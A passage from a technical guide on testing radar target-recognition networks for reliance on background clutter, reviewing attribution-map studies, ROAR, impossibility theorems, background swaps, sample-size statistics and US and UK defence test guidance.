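In all these experiments, whoever scored the maps knew where the cue was, which a tester with a new recognizer doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues addressed this in a 2022 experiment with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three cues, one at a time, in a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes, and a slight blur of the background. They trained five networks for each condition.

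The published scores allow a direct comparison that is more informative than any single average. For images that contain the tag, they measure how closely the map resembles an ideal map that marks only the tag. In each cell below, the first SSIM value is for networks that rely on the tag and the second is for normal networks that ignore it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
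| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A useful method would have a high first value and a low second one. The average difference is only 0.08, and for gradients on dogs it goes the wrong way. Someone who saw a map marking the tag would learn little about whether the network used it. (SSIM probably exaggerates the problem. It counts areas where both maps are dark as a match, and most of an ideal tag map is dark.)

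Of the three cues, the blur is most like MSTAR's clutter, because it is a faint change of texture across the whole background. For networks that relied on the blur, the similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, depending on method and dataset. The four methods missed the blur even when the scorer knew it was there. An appendix table in the same paper lists much higher values for the hand X-rays with blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a different label, so the experiment needs to be rerun to establish the exact figures.

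To imitate a tester who doesn't know about the cue, they also compared the maps of cue-reliant and normal networks on images without any cue. When the planted cue was the tag, the SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the three methods other than Guided Backprop. They conclude that such maps would not alert anyone. By their own rule of thumb, though, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the SSIM values lack a baseline, and two normal networks trained from different seeds will also produce somewhat different maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of cue-reliant and normal models, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues after all.

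That argument is less helpful than it seems, because a tester needs both sets of maps to detect a difference between them. A tester with a suspect recognizer rarely has an otherwise identical one without the suspected flaw.

The papers also tested people. In the 2020 study, 54 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. For models with other faults, such as randomized weights, participants mostly ignored the maps and judged by the models' wrong answers. A model that relies on backgrounds gives no wrong answers to notice if the test images pair breeds with the same backgrounds as the training images.

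The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some of the participants were told that spurious cues were possible. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the cue-reliant model a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been told. Those who saw no explanation of the model's predictions gave it a median of 4, so the maps made people a little warier but didn't lead them to reject it. Only the group that had been warned and used TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user supplies as example images, so the user has to think of the cue first.

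Adebayo and colleagues therefore limit attribution maps to confirming a visible cue that somebody already suspects. The map has to be computed on an image that contains the cue, and for the class associated with that cue. If a network may have linked bright ground to the BRDM2, the relevant map is of the BRDM2 score on chips with bright ground. A map of the T72 score on dark ground would not test for that link, even if it looked perfect.

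Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 paper tested Grad-CAM, so their numbers don't apply to it directly. Some evidence also supports other methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a background cue modelled on the 2020 experiment. The cue was a blue sky, which again is something anyone can see. Integrated gradients marked both the aeroplane and the sky, while a version combined with SmoothGrad-Squared picked out the sky.

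### Removing the marked pixels and retraining

A test without planted cues would be more convenient, because it could use any dataset. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
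3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and test them on altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing randomly chosen pixels.

Accuracy should fall faster with a better map. Retraining is meant to remove the effect of the fill that replaces deleted pixels, which can be large. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on intact ImageNet photographs. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, it scored 0.5% without retraining and 63.5% with it, so only about 13 of the 76 points lost without retraining can be attributed to missing information.

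"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 ways of mapping which pixels matter to a model's decision, using three photo collections. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better.

A correct map can fail ROAR because ROAR tests one network's map by training another network. Zhou and colleagues give the simplest case, in which either of two features is enough for the task. If the original network uses only the first feature, its correct map will fail because the retrained network switches to the second. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide the loss of one, but expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last of them is removed.

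This problem is severe on MSTAR. If a network relied entirely on the outer ground, and a map correctly marked that ground, the network retrained without it would still recognize the vehicles from the central square, on which Shaya's network scored 98.5%. The map would therefore score very poorly under ROAR. A map that marked the central square would score well, because removing the square would lower the retrained network's accuracy by about 25 points. This would be true whichever network the map was meant to explain, so on MSTAR, ROAR gives good scores to maps that mark the vehicle even when the recognizer doesn't use it.

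ROAR may also reward smoothness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. Smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness, both in ROAR and in the later variant by Rong and colleagues. A good ROAR score for Grad-CAM is therefore weak evidence in its favor.

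### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Experiments with planted cues don't show whether a better method might solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves limits for methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the credits given to the features add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on a baseline image. Linearity means that when features don't interact, each gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

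Suppose clutter brightness contributes to the score for "BRDM2" independently of everything else in the image. The clutter adds 0 at the black baseline and 4 at this chip's brightness of 10, so the two properties together require its credit to be 4. Two networks can meet these conditions and still respond differently when the clutter is dimmed to 8. In one, the contribution stays at 4, while in the other it falls to −3 and the answer changes. The two maps give the clutter identical credit, although only the second network fails on slightly darker ground.

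The theorem generalizes this. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near an image isn't tied to its value at the baseline, then such a map can't guarantee better than random guessing about how the model would respond to a changed input. Deep networks presumably meet this condition, since they can represent almost any function. The paper applies the result to spurious features.

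The result concerns what a user can justifiably conclude from a map without strong assumptions about the training method or the data. A map may still happen to be right, and extra assumptions can justify relying on it. Planted-cue experiments can provide evidence for such assumptions in a given setting. The proof also covers only complete and linear methods. Grad-CAM generally isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but this doesn't show that Grad-CAM works.

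When features are correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. If one network relies more on grass than on the turret, and an equally accurate network does the reverse, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie.

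Variation between training runs is a minor concern for a tester with one finished recognizer, because only that recognizer's own ranking matters. But a claim about an architecture or a dataset, such as "ResNet-18 looks at the target on MSTAR", can't rest on a map from a single training run. The paper's remedy is to average over many trained models and accept ties among correlated features.

The work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't overturned the earlier findings, but it hasn't tested them enough either. The theory has become more restrictive, and the criticism of ROAR has held up. For vision transformers, a map that changes when the weights are randomized doesn't establish that the map can detect a background cue. There seem to be no planted-cue results for radar foundation models.

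### Do masking and swapping detect a planted cue?

Most of these studies assume that altering the image is a valid test. The spurious score is itself a kind of swap, because it is based on how a model's answer changes when the cue is added to an image. Yang and Kim relied partly on masking to confirm which cues their networks used. Citing a spurious score as proof that swaps detect spurious cues would be circular, but there is some independent evidence.

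Masking comes out well in Yang and Kim. Every object appeared equally often in every scene, so the scene could not help a network to name the object, and one knows this from the design without masking anything. When grey replaced the scene, the object network lost no accuracy, which is a correct acquittal. The scene network fell to about 10%, a correct detection. (Their object removal doesn't test masking, because it used the original scenes, which have no hole in them.)

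This result seems at odds with Hooker and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell to 0.5% and most of the drop was an artifact of deleting pixels. The difference probably comes from how the pixels were removed. Hooker's team deleted pixels scattered over the whole image, which destroyed every edge, while Yang and Kim greyed out the scene and left the object intact. Yang and Kim's networks had also been trained on pasted objects with hard outlines. A radar network trained only on natural chips may be less robust to a greyed-out background, as the fill-value results for MSTAR suggest.

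The best evidence for background swaps is Xiao and colleagues' BG-gap, which was near zero for the one network they trained on random-class backgrounds and clearly positive for the other three. But four networks, only one of them without the flaw, are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

No published experiment on military imagery appears to measure how often any of these diagnostics detects a planted background cue or raises a false alarm. Two experiments come close. The 2026 work on quantum-inspired SAR classification, which put different speckle behind each vehicle type, shows that a cue can be planted in radar chips. Geng and colleagues' swapped test set distinguished their networks trained on ordinary MSTAR chips from those trained with random clutter every time, though the second group had the advantage of being trained on composites.

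A fairer version would use composites for both groups from the start, as in the recipe for brighter clutter above. Any accuracy the clean networks then lose when their test vehicles are moved to new ground is error from the swap itself. A suspect recognizer would have to lose clearly more than that before anyone could attribute the loss to the background.

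## Choosing the tests, sizing them and reporting the result

The tests a team can choose depend on its access to the data and the model, and the contract often determines that access before testing begins.

| Test | Training chips | Region masks | Finished model | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter-only and target-only controls | Yes, with labels | A fixed square is enough | Not needed | The right to train new networks on the chips |
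| Test-time masking | No | Yes | Feed in altered chips, read the answers | |
| Background swap | Yes, to know which ground goes with which class | Yes, close outlines | Feed in altered chips, read the answers | Vehicle-free ground from the same sensor, if possible |
| Held-out collection site | Only a list of the training sites | No | Run it on new chips | A new field collection |
| Saliency, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | No | Only to score the map | Weights and layer activations | |
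| LIME, KernelSHAP | No | Only to score the map | Feed in altered chips, read the scores | |
| Planted-cue check of a diagnostic | Yes | Yes | Not needed | The vendor's training recipe and the right to retrain |

Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, test organizations help the program manager write contracts that give access to training data, trained parameters and training methods. The program manager must also give the test organizations the metadata. For background tests, the metadata need to include the site, date, flight and parking spot of every image chip. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) tells contracting teams to consider access to data, algorithms and models.

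### When the vendor supplies a sealed model

A tester who can submit chips and read the scores can still use masking, background swaps, changes of clutter brightness, LIME and KernelSHAP. If the model returns only a name, masking and swaps still work, but the tester needs more chips because they can't see score changes too small to change the name.

Without the training data, though, the tester doesn't know which ground the model may have linked to which vehicle, and so can't build the same-class control. The tester can partly make up for this by pasting every vehicle onto every available piece of ground and counting how often the model gives each vehicle name on each piece. If the model answers "BRDM2" for several different vehicles on one meadow, it is responding to that meadow. Finding no such pattern is only weak evidence that the model ignores the ground, because the available pieces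 may not include any that resemble the ground in the training data.

Some systems don't let the tester submit chips. For these systems, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends using simulation to help test for typical machine learning failures, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input. The team can also swap backgrounds physically, by driving the same vehicle onto different ground and parking different vehicles on the same ground. This leaves no seams and keeps the real shadows and corner echoes, but it takes field time, and the team has to keep the viewing angle and weather as constant as it can. A buyer can avoid the problem by asking for better access in the contract. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, from a European Defence Agency working group, takes the position that testers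 should be able to control the input data.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM don't work on a sealed model. The vendor can still run the clutter-only control on its own data, and an official can ask for the masked chips and the code along with the score.

### From cheap to costly

1. **Check the records.** Draw up a table of classes against sites, flights and parking spots. If test chips come from the same spots as training chips, the accuracy figure is no evidence about new ground, and the team should split the data again before doing anything else. If a class appears at only one site, no new split can test that class elsewhere, and the programme needs more data.
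2. **Train the clutter-only control**, together with a network that receives only the mask's position. If the position alone beats chance by much, repair the mask. If the clutter score is well above that of the position network, the collection is flawed, and the programme should change how it collects data and make a background swap compulsory. A score near chance lets the work continue but doesn't clear the model.
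3. **Change the clutter brightness** by 3 decibels in each direction in the finished model's test chips. A sharp fall when the clutter gets dimmer is reason enough to send the model back for training with more varied clutter, before anyone pays for composites.
4. **Mask regions with at least two fills**, after checking which name the model gives to an all-black chip. If the conclusion changes with the fill, drop this test and rely on the swap.
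5. **Swap the backgrounds**, with same-class, different-class and neutral ground, matched in brightness. If accuracy is clearly lower on different-class ground than on same-class ground, stop and retrain. If it falls equally on both, repair the composites first.
6. **Make attribution maps** only if somebody suspects a particular cue, and only with a method that has found a planted cue of that kind in a similar network. A map that marks the suspected cue is a reason to run a swap on that cue. No map should be a reason to accept a model.
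7. **Test at held-out sites.** If accuracy collapses, the programme should stop claiming that the recognizer works away from its training sites, whatever the cause.

The field collection comes last because it is expensive, but it also takes the longest to arrange, so a good time to start booking it is when the clutter-only score comes back high. It is still needed if the cheaper tests find no problem, because none of them uses unedited chips from new ground.

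### Reading the results together

| Result pattern | Most likely reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High clutter-only score, little loss under background swap | The collection contains a shortcut that this model hardly uses | Continue to the held-out sites, but fix the data before anyone retrains on them |
| High clutter-only score, much lower accuracy on different-class than on same-class ground | The model uses the shortcut | Reject it, or retrain with varied backgrounds |
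| Clutter-only score near chance, but a gap between same-class and different-class ground | The control network missed the cue, or the cue combines vehicle and ground, like their brightness ratio | Check that the swap matched brightness, and try a stronger control network |
| Equal losses on same-class and different-class ground | The pasting does the damage | Draw no conclusion about the background until the composites are better |
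| Large loss with a black fill, little loss under background swap | The fill caused most of the loss | Give the swap more weight |
| Ground bright on the attribution map, no gap under background swap | The ground raises all class scores alike, or the map is wrong | Map the difference between the top two classes, and trust the swap over the map |
| Clean Grad-CAM map, collapse at a new site | The map missed a shortcut, or the vehicles look different there | Don't field the model at new sites, and look for the cause with composites |
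| Little loss under background swap, collapse at a new site | The vehicles' own appearance has changed | Collect more angles and conditions, since varied backgrounds alone won't help |
| Good accuracy at a new site, but a gap under background swap | The new site happened to contain no misleading ground | Test more sites, and assume that an opponent could find such ground |

A collapse at a new site is the hardest pattern to trace. The team can mix the two sites by pasting vehicles from the old site onto the new ground, and vehicles from the new site onto the old ground. Suppose accuracy is 95% at the old site and 30% at the new one. If old vehicles on new ground score 85% and new vehicles on old ground score 35%, most of the trouble is in how the vehicles look. If the two composite scores are the other way round, most of it is in the ground. (These figures are invented, and real composites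 need the usual control for pasting.)

### How many chips a clutter-only test needs

With ten equal classes and 300 independent test chips, the standard error of a score at chance level (10%) is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

Adding 1.96 standard errors gives about 13.4%, so a clutter-only score above that (41 or more chips correct) differs from chance at the 95% level. A test of this size can still miss a weak cue. If the network's true accuracy on such chips is 15%, the test will detect the cue only about three times in four. Detecting it nine times in ten takes about 440 chips.

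The threshold applies to a single score that the team planned in advance. If a team tries three networks with three mask sizes and reports the best of the nine scores, the probability of a false alarm rises from 2.5% to as much as 22%. Dividing the 2.5% by nine corrects for this and moves the threshold to 14.8%.

The word "independent" matters more than either adjustment. If a clutter-only network takes the bushes around one parked vehicle for the T72's ground, it will probably call most of that vehicle's chips "T72", so the answers are right or wrong in blocks. If each block has m chips and the correlation between the results within a block is ρ, the number of chips is worth only

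n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 chips from 30 parked vehicles, ten chips each, and assume ρ = 0.5. The 300 chips are then worth about 55, the standard error is 4.1 points, and the threshold rises from 13.4% to about 18%. A clutter-only score of 15% would pass as a discovery under the first calculation and as noise under the second.

Nobody knows ρ in advance, but resampling whole blocks (a cluster bootstrap) avoids having to assume a value:

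1. Group the test chips by vehicle if the claim is about other vehicles of the same type, or by site if it is about other places.
2. Draw as many groups as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. When grouping by vehicle, do this separately within each class.
3. Compute the score on all the chips in the groups drawn.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

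If each class has only one vehicle, every draw within a class returns the same chips and the interval has zero width. The score is still uncertain, because the data don't show how much vehicles of one type differ, and more photographs of the same vehicle won't change that. The method also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a handful of groups, and three collection sites leave a lot of uncertainty under any method.

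### When a paired test is stronger

In a background swap, vehicles that are hard to recognize on one kind of ground tend to be hard on the other too, and a paired test removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

Let b be the number of vehicles that the model names correctly only on same-class ground, and c the number that it names correctly only on different-class ground. Vehicles that it gets right on both or wrong on both don't count towards the difference. McNemar's test uses

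z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 95% level. In the earlier example of 200 vehicles, with b = 30 and c = 10, z is 3.2 and the 10-point gap has a 95% interval from about 4 to 16 points. If accuracy was 85% on one ground and 75% on the other, two separate sets of vehicles would need about 330 vehicles each to measure the gap as precisely.

Pairing loses its advantage if success on one ground is unrelated to success on the other. It also doesn't remove dependence between chips. If a vehicle supplies twenty cut-outs, the team should resample all twenty together. Ten vehicles pasted onto the same piece of ground also share its oddities, so using many pieces is better.

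To plan a swap, the team needs to guess d, the share of vehicles that the model gets right on only one of the two grounds. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap g requires roughly 7.84 × d / g² independent pairs. With d = 20% and a gap of 5 points, that is about 630 pairs.

An official who wants to accept a model needs a different rule, because a small test will usually show no significant gap even when a real one exists. The programme should set the largest tolerable gap before the test, then require the whole 95% interval to lie below it. Suppose the limit is 5 points. With 200 vehicles and b = c = 10, the measured gap is zero and the interval reaches 4.4 points, so the model passes. With 50 vehicles and the same proportions, the measured gap is still zero but the interval reaches 8.8 points, so the model does not pass.

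### What the report must contain

Another team can check the result only if the report gives:

- the exact version of the model, and whether anyone retrained it after the test
- the masks as files, with their source, their size, and whether they cover the shadow and the echoes at the vehicle's edge
- the fill values, and whether the team applied them to the raw radar data or to display images, before or after normalizing brightness
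- the list of chips in each split, with the vehicle, parking spot, flight, date and site of each
- the source of every pasted background, and the target-to-clutter ratio before and after pasting
- the seeds, the number of training runs, and the score of each run, not only the best or the mean
- the chance level, the share of the largest class, and the score from the mask's position alone
- results for each class and each site as counts, including which wrong names the model gave
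- for paired tests, the four counts: right on both grounds, right only on one, right only on the other, wrong on both
- for maps, the method, the layer, the size of the grid before enlargement, the class mapped, and the rule for choosing the chips shown
- the failures: runs that didn't converge, chips that the team dropped and why, and tests that it planned but didn't finish.

The incorrect labels show whether the model is defaulting to one answer. Without the random seeds, a reader can't tell a stable result from a lucky run. The Department of Defense's manual notes more generally that training on the same data can produce different models in different runs.

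US programmes can record much of this in documents they already have to produce. Under the manual, the test strategy must include data cards, which describe how a dataset was made, and model cards, which describe what a model can and can't do. One reason to record the model's version, according to the department's developmental guidebook, is that each retraining on new data changes performance by an amount that generally can't be predicted. The result of a background-swap test is therefore evidence only about the version tested.

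### What official guidance asks for

*Data independence.* The US manual requires an independent test set that shares "no common instance" with the developers' data and that the testers withhold from the developers. A chip showing the same vehicle on the same spot in another polarization would still meet the "no common instance" requirement, because it is a different chip. But the manual also calls for new examples from outside the training distribution and suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data, which gives a tester grounds to demand a held-out site.

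The Department of Defense's guidebook describes the common practice of setting aside 10 to 30% of a dataset, and advises checking that the parts are statistically similar. Random splits pass that check easily, but they hide background shortcuts. JSP 936 has a similar check for datasets that a team has divided, but another paragraph goes further and says that teams should, where possible, collect verification data separately from training data. It doesn't specify that the verification data should come from a different place.

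Under JSP 936, teams must demonstrate performance across the whole operational design domain (the conditions the developers designed the system for), including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. They must also show that the system behaves safely outside that domain. Under the US manual, test data should represent operations, and test plans should identify conditions likely to push the system beyond its expected limits. A programme that lists types of terrain among those conditions has a basis for testing each type.

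The guidebook calls for assurance that a model makes its decisions "for the right reasons". One of its questions for testers is whether anyone has used explanation methods, such as saliency maps, Shapley values and LIME, "and/or" metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect, or none, on the output. A background swap is a metamorphic test. Because of the "and/or", a team could answer the question with saliency maps alone, which would be a poor choice because such maps have done badly on planted cues.

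The Ministry of Defence puts less weight on explanation. It accepts that explaining a single decision can be impossible and relies on testing to establish the overall risk, though it also wants models to be interpretable enough for their use. It comes closest to the background problem in a paragraph on synthetic data, which warns that AI can respond to different features than a person would. This warning applies to teams that train on background composites, since these are synthetic data.

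Neither the procedures in the US manual nor the requirements in JSP 936 Part 1 mention clutter-only controls, background masking or background swaps. Part 2 is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the UK's defence laboratory. A programme can therefore comply with the US manual and the published British requirements without running any of these controls, unless its own test plan requires them.

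When the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936 in November 2024, it reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still working on a certification standard for responsible AI. An AI handbook for NATO commanders from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) explains how AI systems learn and produce their outputs. It is meant to help commanders make decisions about adopting AI, not to make them technical experts.

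Programmes may also not follow published guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, whose tasks include identifying targets automatically. Four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The survey covered those principles, not the test manual, and some projects were at an early stage. Even so, an official reviewing a recognizer should ask for the chip lists and counts rather than accept a statement that the programme followed the guidance.
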